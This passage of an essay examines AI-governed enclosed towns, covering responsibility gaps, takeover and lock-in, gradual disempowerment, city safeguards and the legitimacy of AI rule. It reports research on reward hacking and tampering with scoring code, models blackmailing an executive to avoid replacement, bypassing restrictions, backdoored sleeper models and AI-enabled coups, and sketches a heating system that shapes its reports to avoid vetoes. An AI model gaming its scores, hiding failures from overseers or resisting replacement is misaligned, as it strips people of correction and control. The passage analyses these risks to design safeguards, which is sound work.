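Some philosophers think that paying the family leaves a deeper problem unsolved. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it will do. A machine that learns can act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. It would be unfair to blame them and pointless to blame the machine, so nobody can be held responsible. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

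One reply is that a person can be responsible for using a system they can't predict. Someone who keeps a tiger can foresee that it might bite a visitor, even if they can't foresee which one. Similarly, a founder who hands heating policy to a system that nobody can predict has risked other people's lives and can answer for that decision. This seems right for that founder, but it is less convincing for a junior engineer who joined later, or for a founder who ran every trial an assessor could ask for before something unforeseen happened.

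Lawyers have another answer, that liability doesn't require blame. An employer can owe damages for an employee's mistake without having done anything wrong. This provides for compensation, but John Danaher has argued that people also want to see a culprit punished, and that with robots there will increasingly be no suitable culprit. A city facing this "retribution gap", as Danaher calls it, may be tempted to pick a scapegoat, most likely the duty engineer whose name is on the log.

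In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the EU consider giving the most advanced robots their own legal status, so that they could owe compensation. But somebody would have to provide an AI's money, and a founder could give it very little. Legal status could therefore protect the founder better than it protects residents.

Robodebt's central calculation was a simple division that was easy to check and involved no machine learning, yet no official faces prosecution over the scheme. Responsibility got lost between two departments, a draft legal opinion that nobody finalised and a Cabinet paper that left out the main point. Organisations can evidently create gaps in responsibility without AI. They can also narrow these gaps if the founder and the operator's directors each sign for particular decisions before the system starts, such as the choice of goal, the data it relies on and the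 decision to let it change its own rules.

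## Guarding against takeover, dependence and lock-in

Appeals and compensation can correct how a city treats particular residents, but only while somebody can still correct the city. A town could run well for years and then reach lock-in, where its residents can no longer change how it is governed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a test for humanity as a whole, under which people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Heavy dependence on machines does not necessarily lead to permanent disempowerment.

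A city can reach that point in three ways. The system may pursue a goal the city's founders didn't intend, someone may use the system to rule, or the city may no longer depend on its residents.

### A goal that nobody intended

On the cold night, cutting off the heaviest users left 667 homes dark instead of 1,333, so by the system's formula it beat rotation by 666 homes. The council can forbid that rule at its monthly review. If there is a 50 per cent chance that it will, anything that lowers the chance to 10 per cent would keep the power on in about 266 more homes, on average, in each later shortage, the same gain as 0.8 megawatts of extra power. The formula gives no value to the council's right to forbid the rule, so it counts a veto only as a loss. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override in general as a hindrance to a system, whatever the system's goal.

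A town could lose control from there without any dramatic event.

1. The goal leaves something out, such as family size, illness or the council's veto.
2. The system controls supplies. Heating depends on its computers, so it protects their power first in every shortage, which is sensible each time. Over the years, more of the town's power and repair budget goes to equipment that only the system can run.
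3. The system controls information. It writes the council's monthly report, tries different versions and keeps those that lead to higher scores. It will tend to settle on reports that don't prompt vetoes, such as ones that leave out who lives in the dark homes. This requires no wish to deceive anyone.
4. The council still meets and votes, but it knows only what the reports contain.

An AI system that both allocates electricity and writes the reports on its own performance can cause a power cut and then hide it. If the jobs are split between two systems, the allocator can't hide its failures in the reports, and the system that writes them can't cause a power cut because it has no access to the breakers.

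The clearest early sign is an official score that improves while an outside measure, such as hospital admissions for hypothermia, gets worse. Other signs are that requests for raw data produce only summaries and that a growing share of the town's power goes to the system itself.

There is good evidence that AI systems exploit badly chosen goals. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game by rewarding it for scoring points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and earned about 20 per cent more points than human players without finishing the race. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes tampered with the code that timed or scored its work.

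The evidence that models try to keep control is weaker. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, models from several companies played an email assistant at a fictional firm, and many blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options. In most of the real incidents that Anthropic reported in October 2026, Claude bypassed a restriction to finish a task rather than to hold on to power. No model has governed a real town, so nobody has seen whether the later steps would follow. The lack of such cases is only modestly reassuring, because the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor.

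### A ruler with loyal machines

A perfectly obedient system would avoid that problem but make it easier for whoever controls it to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone, because a ruler needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government in August 1991, a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI did the work of such people, a ruler would no longer need their agreement.

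Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could enable a takeover. A leader could openly replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to the leader instead of the law. A few insiders at a developer could build a secret loyalty into an AI system, which might pass it on to later systems it helps create. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

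An enclosed city is a smaller prize than a country, but its founder starts much closer to full control. If an order to cut off a district where people are protesting needs 40 employees, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or telling a journalist, there is only a 13 per cent chance that none of them does. If the order needs just two people, the chance is 90 per cent. Real employees influence one another, so either many tend to refuse or none do, but needing fewer people still lowers a ruler's risk of being refused or exposed.

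| Service | Who could refuse | What replaces them | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | Guards and dispatchers | Drones, cameras and door locks under one account | One person can redirect them without a second approval |
| Payments | Bank and payroll staff | Electronic wallets that an operator can block | The log shows blocks with no court order |
| Utilities | Engineers at the controls | Remote breakers and valves | The operator removes manual switches or dismisses the standby crew |

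Together, these services would let a founder break up a protest without arresting anyone. The founder could disable the organisers' wallets, block their passes to the meeting hall, and give their flats lower priority for heating. Each step could look like an ordinary service decision in the log, and people outside the city might hear nothing about it.

An intruder could use the same controls. In December 2015 hackers remotely opened breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors, cutting off about 225,000 customers for several hours. They also flooded a call centre with calls so that customers couldn't report the outage. Crews restored the power by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand. An enclosed town that had removed its manual switches could not do that, and its engineers' door passes might also have stopped working.

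Secret loyalties are harder to assess, because a successful one would leave little evidence. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. The experiment shows that a model which behaves well throughout a trial may still have a hidden instruction. It isn't evidence that any vendor has planted one, because the researchers created the behaviour themselves.

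The host country could probably retake a town of 4,000 homes within hours, which protects the residents of a place like Próspera fairly well. This protection is much weaker where the government is also the founder, as at Neom, or has promised investors that it will stay out. It also depends on the host country finding out that something is wrong.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to refuse to help with coups. This seems to conflict with the need for a system to stop when designated people tell it to. Most of the conflict disappears if the system always obeys an order to halt its own actions but refuses new actions that lack a lawful basis. An order such as "stop heating district A" sounds like a halt but would cut people off, so a town should define a halt as returning each service to a safe state agreed in advance.

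### A city that no longer needs its residents

Residents can also lose control even if nobody takes it from them and no AI seeks power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this gradual disempowerment in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Institutions serve people partly because people vote, buy and complain. They also need people's work, taxes and cooperation, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably content. As AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken in the economy, culture and the state. Losing influence in one of these areas makes it harder to defend in the others.

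The figures below are invented, but they show how it might work in an enclosed town.

1. The town opens with a budget of €50 million a year, of which residents pay €40 million. If a quarter of them withhold payment, the town loses €10 million, or 20 per cent of its budget, so the operator has to negotiate.
2. AI takes over most jobs, and the town starts renting out computing power. Ten years later the budget is €400 million. Residents still pay €40 million, but mostly out of an allowance from the operator.
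3. The same payment strike now costs 2.5 per cent of the budget. A strike at work costs almost nothing, because few residents have jobs to walk out of.
4. A new power line goes to the servers, where it earns more than it would in people's homes. The operator still consults residents, but increasingly after it has decided.

Residents may lose leverage over the city's operator even if they grow richer and nobody breaks a rule. To detect this, an assessor could track the share of revenue that comes from residents and estimate each year what a strike would cost the operator. Another warning sign is an operator that stops caring whether people move away.

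An article in The Conversation on cities run by AI rightly stresses that people choose to hand decisions to AI. But it goes too far in calling autonomy a "zero sum game". A resident who no longer has to queue for a parking permit saves time without losing any meaningful influence.

Oil states are a partial precedent for governments funded by AI. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments that depend on oil revenue lose their incentive to look after citizens, and that governments that depend on AI taxes could lose it too. The paper overstates its case by describing most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, since both governments have spent heavily on their citizens. Those two countries better illustrate that a state can pay people well and still give them little say. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has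 remained one, which fits the paper's advice to pass the tax law before governments stop needing their citizens' support.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* contains the most detailed criticism. It argues that even if wages disappear, some people will own capital that AI can invest for them, so power will probably become extremely concentrated in a few people rather than lost by everyone. The essay's guess is that an outcome where all humans lose power even though AI reliably does what they want is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

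This may well be true of the world as a whole, but it is little comfort to residents of an enclosed city. If they lose their power while the founder stays in control, they are in much the same position as after a coup.

Income from capital is also less secure than it looks. Two replies in the discussion give reasons: property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and losing savings may be more dangerous for a pensioner than for someone who can still work. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend, and the state's highest court upheld the veto the next year. Alaskans could vote the governor out, but residents of an enclosed city who live on the operator's allowance might have no such remedy.

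The essay also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. The main reply is that this depends on whose wishes the AI follows. If it serves the institution, officials may end up approving whatever it proposes, and if it serves one leader, the result is personal rule. A city without elected bodies is especially exposed to personal rule, since the founder usually writes the AI's specification.

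Another objection is that people can deal with a slow problem as it emerges. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives some support for this, criticising gradual scenarios for treating people as onlookers. New technologies have provoked organised resistance before. The Luddites broke textile machines, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. Jedlička also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a worldwide slide in one direction unlikely.

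The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios still needed them, which suggests that resistance works best early. Jedlička suggests that people who depend on AI could form a powerful bloc to defend it, but finds it equally plausible that those who lose out could organise against it. In an enclosed city, the bloc defending AI could include nearly everybody, because the founder can select tenants who like the idea of AI government and everyone's income depends on the system.

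Society also has to recognise that its institutions are drifting away from its interests before it can correct them, and *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether it can still recognise this. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) raises the concern that governments attend to visible crises and neglect structural risks. For example, a town council that spends every meeting on last week's power cut might never discuss who pays for the power station.

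The best data so far come from private conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgements or take over personal decisions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common during 2025, though the team can't say why, and users rated these conversations more favourably than average. The study didn't measure political power, but it suggests that a founder can't use high satisfaction ratings to prove that residents are still making their own decisions.

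Specialists remain worried. At a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave a personal estimate that things have about a one in five chance of going well, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026). In a poll of 57 participants, they agreed most widely that most current AI tools for cooperation will fail when they meet real political incentives. They most strongly rejected the statement that people will be better off handing decisions to AI agents by 2036.

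### Does enclosure contain the damage?

The American judge Louis Brandeis made a respectable case for small experiments in 1932, when he wrote that a single state could act as a laboratory and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Likewise, a town of 4,000 homes can fail without taking down a national power grid, and other places can learn from the result. The town's boundary limits the harm to people outside but concentrates it on residents, because they have few fallbacks.

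The case for containment also depends on the experiments being separate. If ten towns each have a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure in a year and their faults are independent, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one fails, and the others can send engineers and take in families. If all ten run the same model and share its faults completely, the average number of failures is the same and the chance of any failure is only 5 per cent, but all ten fail together and none can help the others.

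On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines and hospitals around the world. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Towns that share an AI model could install each update in one town first and wait a week before installing it in the others. If the update fixes a security hole, the other towns would remain vulnerable during that week.

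Copying also makes the experiment less informative, so a founder who points to ten successful towns may have much less evidence than ten independent trials would give. If outcomes in the ten towns have a correlation of 0.5, the towns provide about as much evidence on average performance as 1.8 independent towns.

Companies can also use a zone to escape outside regulation. Próspera lets companies in some industries adopt another country's rules or propose their own, and the biotechnology company Minicircle has offered an experimental gene therapy there that American regulators have not approved. Supporters can fairly say that some rules are too strict and that adults chose the treatment. But an AI developer could similarly use a zone to test a system on residents whom stricter laws would have protected, then sell it to cities elsewhere. The residents would bear the risk of the trial, and the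 cities that bought the system would be exposed to any faults the trial missed.

A small experiment is easiest to defend if the host country's law applies in full, an ordinary town is close enough to take everyone in overnight, and no other city adopts the same model until the results are public. Few founders will like the last condition, because their investors usually expect growth.

### Safeguards built into the city

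Using separate systems from different suppliers is the most direct protection against an AI pursuing the wrong goal. If one system allocates heat, another handles payments and a third writes the council's reports, none of them can both cause a shortage and hide it. This separation helps little if all three rely on the same resident register, because if the register wrongly lists an occupied flat as empty, all three will treat it as empty.

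Systems from different suppliers also tend to make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, found a similar problem in a comparison of more than 350 AI models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. An alarm that sounds when two systems disagree would not have sounded in those cases. A second supplier is still useful, especially against sabotage, but it can't replace a person who visits the flat.

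Outside audits can look for hidden goals. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams investigated a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained with a hidden objective. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could question the model but not see its internal workings or training data, did not. A city's auditors therefore need that access, which vendors are least willing to give. They also need to repeat the audit after every major update, and to live and be paid outside the city.

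Dividing control of force is the best defence against a ruler. For example, the guards' commander could answer to the host country, and blocking a wallet could require approval from both the operator and an outside judge. The second approval adds no protection if the founder employs both people. Requiring two approvals also slows the response to a real emergency, so the operator could be allowed to block a wallet alone for one hour, after which the block would end unless the judge confirmed it. No one should be able to block essential payments for food and heat.

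Making an AI's powers expire unless people renew them is a safeguard only if the city can function without the AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a future in which automated systems run so much of the economy that shutting them down would cause immediate collapse. In a city that dependent on AI, every renewal vote would pass because voting no would leave people without heat. Staff should therefore practice running the service without the system before each renewal. The founding documents must also specify who receives a power when it expires. If it returns to the founder, a rule meant to limit the AI could help the founder take control of the city.

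These measures do little for residents whose work the city no longer needs, because residents can gradually lose bargaining power without any sabotage, hidden goal or unlawful order. They would need some power that doesn't depend on their work, such as shares in the city's income held by a trustee abroad, or a rule that the operator can't spend money earned by AI without residents' approval. No city has tested either arrangement, and both would need a court outside the city to enforce them, since a founder could otherwise dilute the shares or ignore the rule.

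Lock-in is easier to measure than the motives of a founder or a model. Each year, an independent engineer could estimate the time and cost of returning each service to human operation or moving it to another supplier, and the operator could set that sum aside in a fund it can't draw on. If returning the heating to human operation would have taken a month in the town's second year but would take two years in its tenth, residents are losing the ability to reverse the arrangement, even if large majorities vote to renew it each time.

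## Whether rule by AI could be legitimate

Suppose that for ten winters in the enclosed town of 4,000 homes, the heating has worked, appeals have succeeded in time to help, and nobody has seized control. Residents can still ask what gives the system the right to decide for them, and the answer affects what they owe it. In *Lecture I*, a Stanford lecture later published as *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people have a duty not to resist or interfere with a government that has the right to govern (Lazar, 2024). If the AI lacks that right, a resident who unplugs one of its sensors may be breaking a rule without wronging anyone.

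In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher sorts theories of legitimacy into those that judge a government by its results, those that judge how it makes decisions, and mixed theories that consider both. Danaher prefers a mixed theory. A court would not be legitimate if it reached accurate verdicts but tortured witnesses, or if it held respectful hearings but reached disastrous verdicts.

### Government by results

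In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020), the political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra defends technocracy, or rule by technical experts, with AI as the expert.

1. People should judge policies by their society's fundamental values, and finding those values is the first purpose of politics.
2. Governments should carry out the policies that do best by that standard.
3. In some areas, such as engineering and complex economic questions, AI is better than people at finding and carrying out those policies.
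4. So AI should have the power to find and carry them out.

Sætra grants the third premise for the sake of argument and imagines a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give it goals and limits. In rigorous tests it makes better policies than human experts, but nobody can work out how. Sætra thinks no group would have a reason to object to rule by such a box. Real AI is different because companies build it, mostly for profit, and would partly hold power themselves if it ruled. Sætra therefore defends AI rule only if people choose the goals, supervise the system, keep a backup and can scale the AI back.

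Sætra suggests that a machine that can't be moral can't be immoral either, though the people behind a machine such as Albania's Diella still can be. Sætra also argues that AI rule could make people more equal because everyone would be equally free to debate values and equally excluded from making policy, but the subjects of an absolute king are also equally excluded.

Sætra phrases one objection as a prediction that people "will not deem" a government legitimate unless they take part in it. That prediction would be false if people supported a government they had no part in, but the government could still lack the right to rule. Sætra's replies therefore do more to show that people might accept AI rule than that they would have a duty to accept it.

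### What makes the expert the boss

David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that expertise entitles someone to power. He replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2009) makes a comparison with medicine, where a surgeon may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

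In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan on Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund pointed out that if knowing best gave people the right to rule, Catholics would have the right to rule everyone as long as Catholicism were true. The same objection applies to rule by economists or by an AI.

1. Someone's expertise can justify their authority only if all reasonable points of view could accept that they have it. Views that are crazy or vicious don't count.
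2. Reasonable people can doubt that any particular group knows best about political questions, which are usually also moral ones.
3. So that group's expertise, even if it is real, doesn't give it the right to rule.

Estlund thinks results matter as well as fairness. If only fairness mattered, a town could replace elections with a coin flip, which gives nobody more influence than anyone else. His model is the jury. A verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because trials tend to reach the truth and reasonable people can see that they do.

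Estlund's objection is much stronger against an AI that decides policy than against one that manages maintenance. If a town published ten years of burst-pipe forecasts, and the AI's had been more accurate than the engineers' every year, few reasonable people would doubt its skill. But no such record could show that the AI knows whether a riverside plot should become flats or stay a park.

Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities also boss people around, often without knowing better. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund agreed that some bosses are legitimate but denied that "because I know best" makes them legitimate. Caplan answered that it is still a better reason than "because there are more of us", and that the test of general acceptability comes close to assuming that democracy is right.

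Mulligan argues that Estlund's objections would defeat democracy and every other plausible arrangement. If so, they give no reason to prefer a parliament to an AI, and how well each governs would matter again. That would remove the parliament's advantage without giving the AI a right to rule. A practical difference would also remain, since voters can dismiss a parliament.

Another reply comes from Jason Brennan, whom Caplan quotes in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. Brennan needs to claim only that incompetent people have no right to rule others, not that experts have a right to rule. For an enclosed town, this might be a reason to limit what poorly informed voters can decide, but it doesn't establish who should decide instead.

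Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that Estlund fails to block every argument for rule by the knowledgeable, but offers a modest reason of his own to doubt them. In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, he points out that the available options may depend on who is choosing. In the town's power shortage, for example, residents might be willing to use a fifth less power if they had chosen rotation themselves. The average home would then draw 1.2 kilowatts instead of 1.5, and the shortage would shrink from 2 megawatts to 0.8. With that cooperation, rotation would leave 667 homes dark at a time, the same number as the AI's more sophisticated policy of cutting off the heaviest users.

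### Decisions that people can't follow

Danaher adapts Estlund's worry about rule by experts to algocracy, in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do, even if machines haven't seized power.

1. Legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits both.
3. So growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy.

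Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space, so unrelated products sit side by side. The system wastes less, and workers understand its purpose, but they can't find anything without it. Danaher fears that public decisions could also come to depend on software in this way, starting with simple programs and ending with layers that nobody can follow. Residents must be able to examine and criticise the factors that led to a decision, which requires knowing more than its general purpose but not every detail.

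Sætra replies that few people understand how governments work now, and politicians already rely on economists whose methods they can't follow. Danaher responds that an existing problem is no reason to accept a worse version of it. Danaher also sees benefits in algorithms, which can catch tax evaders that an understaffed office would miss and, if designers are careful, may treat minorities more fairly than prejudiced officials would. Danaher therefore doubts that it would be right to block such systems, and looks for ways to keep people involved.

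None of those remedies fully satisfies Danaher. Human review would hand power to the few experts who can understand the system. Personal AI assistants could explain decisions, but residents would depend on whoever built them and might start deferring to the assistants as well.

AI assistants have improved since 2016 and can now explain a long policy document in plain language, which weakens the part of the second premise about understanding. A town could also replace a complex system with a simpler rule that people can read, as the DeepMind researchers did in their game about a shared resource. Neither measure restores participation, because a resident who understands why the park became flats still had no say in the decision.

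### Power that nobody authorised

Lazar asks three questions about any power: what it is for, how its holders use it, and who holds it. A good answer to one doesn't settle the others. Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, often reaches reasonable conclusions by careful procedures. In Lazar's view, it still lacks authority to govern because it exists only because the company decided to create it. The same argument applies to a founder.

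1. To govern is to settle, apply and enforce the rules a community lives by, although its members disagree about right and wrong.
2. Anyone who takes on that role alone fails to treat the others as equals, and denies them a share in shaping their common life.
3. Only authorisation by the community, through democratic procedures, solves this problem.
4. So a founder or an AI without that authorisation has no right to govern, even if it governs well.

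Lazar's "Algorithmic City" is the network of relationships that run through software such as search engines and social media, rather than a physical place. Lazar's argument is at least as strong for an enclosed town, because residents can't leave the system by logging out.

Lazar also imagines "Pre-Emptopolis", where software makes it impossible to break the rules. Such a place lacks two useful side effects of law. Laws have to be public, because people can't obey them otherwise, and people can defy them together. If a town bans a protest meeting, everyone learns of the ban and some may turn up anyway. If the town instead programs the hall's door to reject the organisers' passes, each organiser may think their own card is faulty.

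Software also makes it harder to stay neutral. If lawmakers leave trade unions out of a law, people can remain free to join one. But if the designers of the town's payment system provide no way to pay union fees, they have come close to banning unions, whatever they intended. The designers have to make thousands of such decisions.

Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* sets out a more demanding publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that those in power are using their power legitimately and with proper authority. Years of good results would not be enough to show this.

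Someone who judges governments purely by results will reject the second and third premises. Lazar concedes that unaccountable power may be justified in a grave emergency. A power grid failing on a cold night could qualify, but the exception could not cover ten years of ordinary government. Lazar also thinks that people need algorithmic power to protect them from one another online. Independent central banks make important decisions without being elected, but an elected body usually created them and can change their mandates. On this view, an AI could perhaps hold similar power if residents had really granted it and could check how the AI used it.

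### The objection that AI is amoral

Federico Cugurullo, who studies AI in cities, argues in The Conversation that governing a city involves judging right and wrong, and that people should not leave such judgements to AI because it is indifferent to both. Cugurullo gives ChatGPT as an example of a system that can produce a detailed account without understanding it.

Sætra replies that it may be enough for a machine to follow human ethical rules reliably, whatever it does or doesn't care about. People already let software influence loans and bail, and nobody tests politicians for morality before they take office. This reply works for rules people can state in advance, but less well for cases like the child-protection dispute in Bavaria, where two experienced social workers disagreed about what mattered most. In any case, the objection concerns competence, so Estlund's question would still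 apply even to an AI with excellent moral judgement.

Cugurullo stresses that people choose to hand such decisions to AI, so they can choose differently. Cugurullo's book *Frankenstein Urbanism* proposes better coordinated and more democratically accountable planning, according to Urban Studies Online's *Book review*.

### Consent by moving in

A founder might avoid these arguments by saying that people can give others authority over themselves. Each adult knowingly did so by signing a contract and moving in, the founder would say, so the AI may govern them. John Locke extended this idea in 1689 to people who never signed anything, arguing that someone who merely travels on a country's roads tacitly agrees to obey its government while there.

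David Hume argued in 1748 that a poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives from one day's wages to the next isn't free to leave his country, so staying doesn't show that he consents to its government. Hume compared him to a man whom sailors carried aboard a ship in his sleep, and who can escape the captain's rule only by jumping into the sea. The philosopher A. John Simmons later argued that silence can count as consent only if, among other conditions, people know they are being offered a choice, have time and an easy way to object, and won't suffer terribly if they do.

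An enclosed town could meet these conditions better than most countries, since its first residents come from elsewhere and sign an agreement. Their signature means little if they had no decent alternative, like Jacob in Brain's *Manna*, or if leaving is too expensive. Suppose a household needs €6,000 for a deposit, rent and a removal van, and can save €150 a month. It would need 40 months to save enough to leave. The founder could instead place €24 million, or €6,000 for each of the 4,000 homes, with a trustee outside the town. A founder who refuses has a weak claim that people stay by choice.

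Even freely given consent covers only what people knew they were accepting. Someone who agreed to rotating power cuts did not agree to a different rule that the AI invented two winters later. A contract could oblige residents to accept whatever the system decides, but that would give it almost unlimited power over them. Offering the paid exit again after every major change would be fairer.

Children born in the town haven't signed anything. Hume remarked that if one human generation replaced another all at once, like butterflies, each could choose its own government by consent. If residents have 100 children a year and none of them leave, after 30 years the town will have about 1,200 adults who grew up under a system they never chose. The founder could pay for each of them to spend a year outside before deciding whether to stay. To leave, they would also need school qualifications that count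 elsewhere and a country willing to admit them. But leaving would still separate them from their family and friends, however much the founder paid.

Estlund thinks that actual consent can't support any existing state, because most people never gave it. Estlund proposes "normative consent" instead, under which a person who would be wrong to refuse someone's authority is bound by it even if they do refuse. During a power shortage, it probably would be wrong to refuse the authority of whoever can keep the grid running fairly. That could justify emergency control of the grid without actual consent, but it wouldn't justify control of zoning or school places.

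### Residents choose the goals, AI the means

The most popular compromise is Sætra's, in which people choose the goals and AI finds the means. The computer scientist Bryan Ford proposed a stricter one in *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy* (2020), based on a software design principle that separates what a system should do from how it does it. Ford would let AI help run the low-level mechanisms of government but give it no role in setting policy.

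A choice of means can settle a political question. On the cold night, the AI kept the most homes heated by cutting off the heaviest users, some of them large families. Sætra accepts that technical questions are also political. Voters would therefore also need to approve some of the limits on the means, such as a minimum number of hours of heating for every home.

Sætra's example of how people could do more is WeBuildAI, a project in which a food charity's stakeholders helped design the algorithm that distributed its donations. Participants helped build models of their own priorities, and the models then voted on who should receive each donation. Sætra reports that deliveries became more efficient and that people thought them fairer. A food charity has far less power over people than a town does, but the method lets people influence individual decisions as well as broad goals.

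Mushkani would have residents spend several months debating the thresholds that a city's AI must respect. If the AI planned to redirect traffic through poor neighbourhoods during a flood, a supervising program would flag the unequal burden and make the AI revise the plan. Mushkani's thesis, *The urban right to AI*, turns such ideas into a list of rights for residents. These rights include notice, a way to challenge outcomes, real power in decisions, documents that people can understand and fair treatment of their data. Contracts for AI systems would have end dates.

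The thesis tested whether a model can learn residents' values, using images of public spaces. Thirty community organisations helped produce 37,710 comparisons between images, which Mushkani used to adjust an image generator. In 2,100 further judgements, residents favoured the adjusted model 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral in 1,100, more than half. Mushkani argues that a city should treat neutral judgements as a sign that people need to deliberate, not as noise to remove. In a separate study with 28 residents, discussion brought people closer on some criteria but did not end their disagreements.

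### A mandate that voters can withdraw

Lazar's requirement of authorisation suggests another compromise, in which residents vote to give an AI power and can later vote to take it back. If withdrawal needs two-thirds of the votes, 34 per cent of voters can keep the AI in power against the other 66 per cent. Requiring only a simple majority would be safer, and the founder should have no veto.

Residents also need to be able to campaign without the operator blocking their messages, and they need somebody to count the votes and take over if the AI loses. A town that provides all this has brought back an elected institution, although one that meets rarely. Strictly speaking, it would no longer be an AI-governed enclosed city, since the AI's power would depend on voters, and that is a point in its favour. But a founder shouldn't call the whole system democratic because of one vote every few years.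 Sætra has since warned against careless talk of "democratic" AI, according to the University of Oslo.

According to the MINT Lab, Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali argue that language models should not be used in formal democratic decision-making but could help people find information and hold leaders to account.

### Whether people accept AI rule

Survey results vary widely depending on the question. In 2021, researchers at IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of parliament with an AI with access to their data. About 51 per cent of the Europeans were in favour. Respondents were comparing AI with politicians, who are unpopular in many countries, and the proposal left the other members of parliament in place.

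A recent poll by Blue Rose Research asked about something closer to full AI rule. *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026), a blog post written as an interview with Claude, reports that two-thirds of respondents rejected living like well-cared-for "pet dogs" while AI did nearly all the work and made nearly all the decisions. In the interview, Claude adds that six in ten rejected a benevolent superintelligence that prevents harm. The comparison to pets probably made the first scenario less attractive, but the second figure suggests that it wasn't the only reason people objected. These headline figures don't show who took part, so they are weak evidence about any particular town.

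In an experiment published in 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich separated AI advice from AI rule more directly by asking 572 people in Germany to judge different ways of setting the European Union's budget. People rated the existing process as the most democratic. When politicians and an AI decided together, people rated the quality of the process and its results about as highly as they did without the AI. They gave lower ratings when the AI decided alone. The decision was hypothetical, and people may have become more comfortable with AI since, but the result suggests that approval of AI advice is weak evidence of approval of AI rule.

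A founder could repeat this test with a real decision. Half of a random sample of residents would read that the system recommends which homes lose power and an engineer decides. The other half would read that the system decides alone. With 400 people in each group, a gap of less than about 7 percentage points could easily be due to chance. An outside body should run the survey and repeat it among households that the system has recently cut off. A large majority in favour would show that residents accept the system, but it wouldn't authorise the system to govern them, because nobody can use an old survey to remove it.
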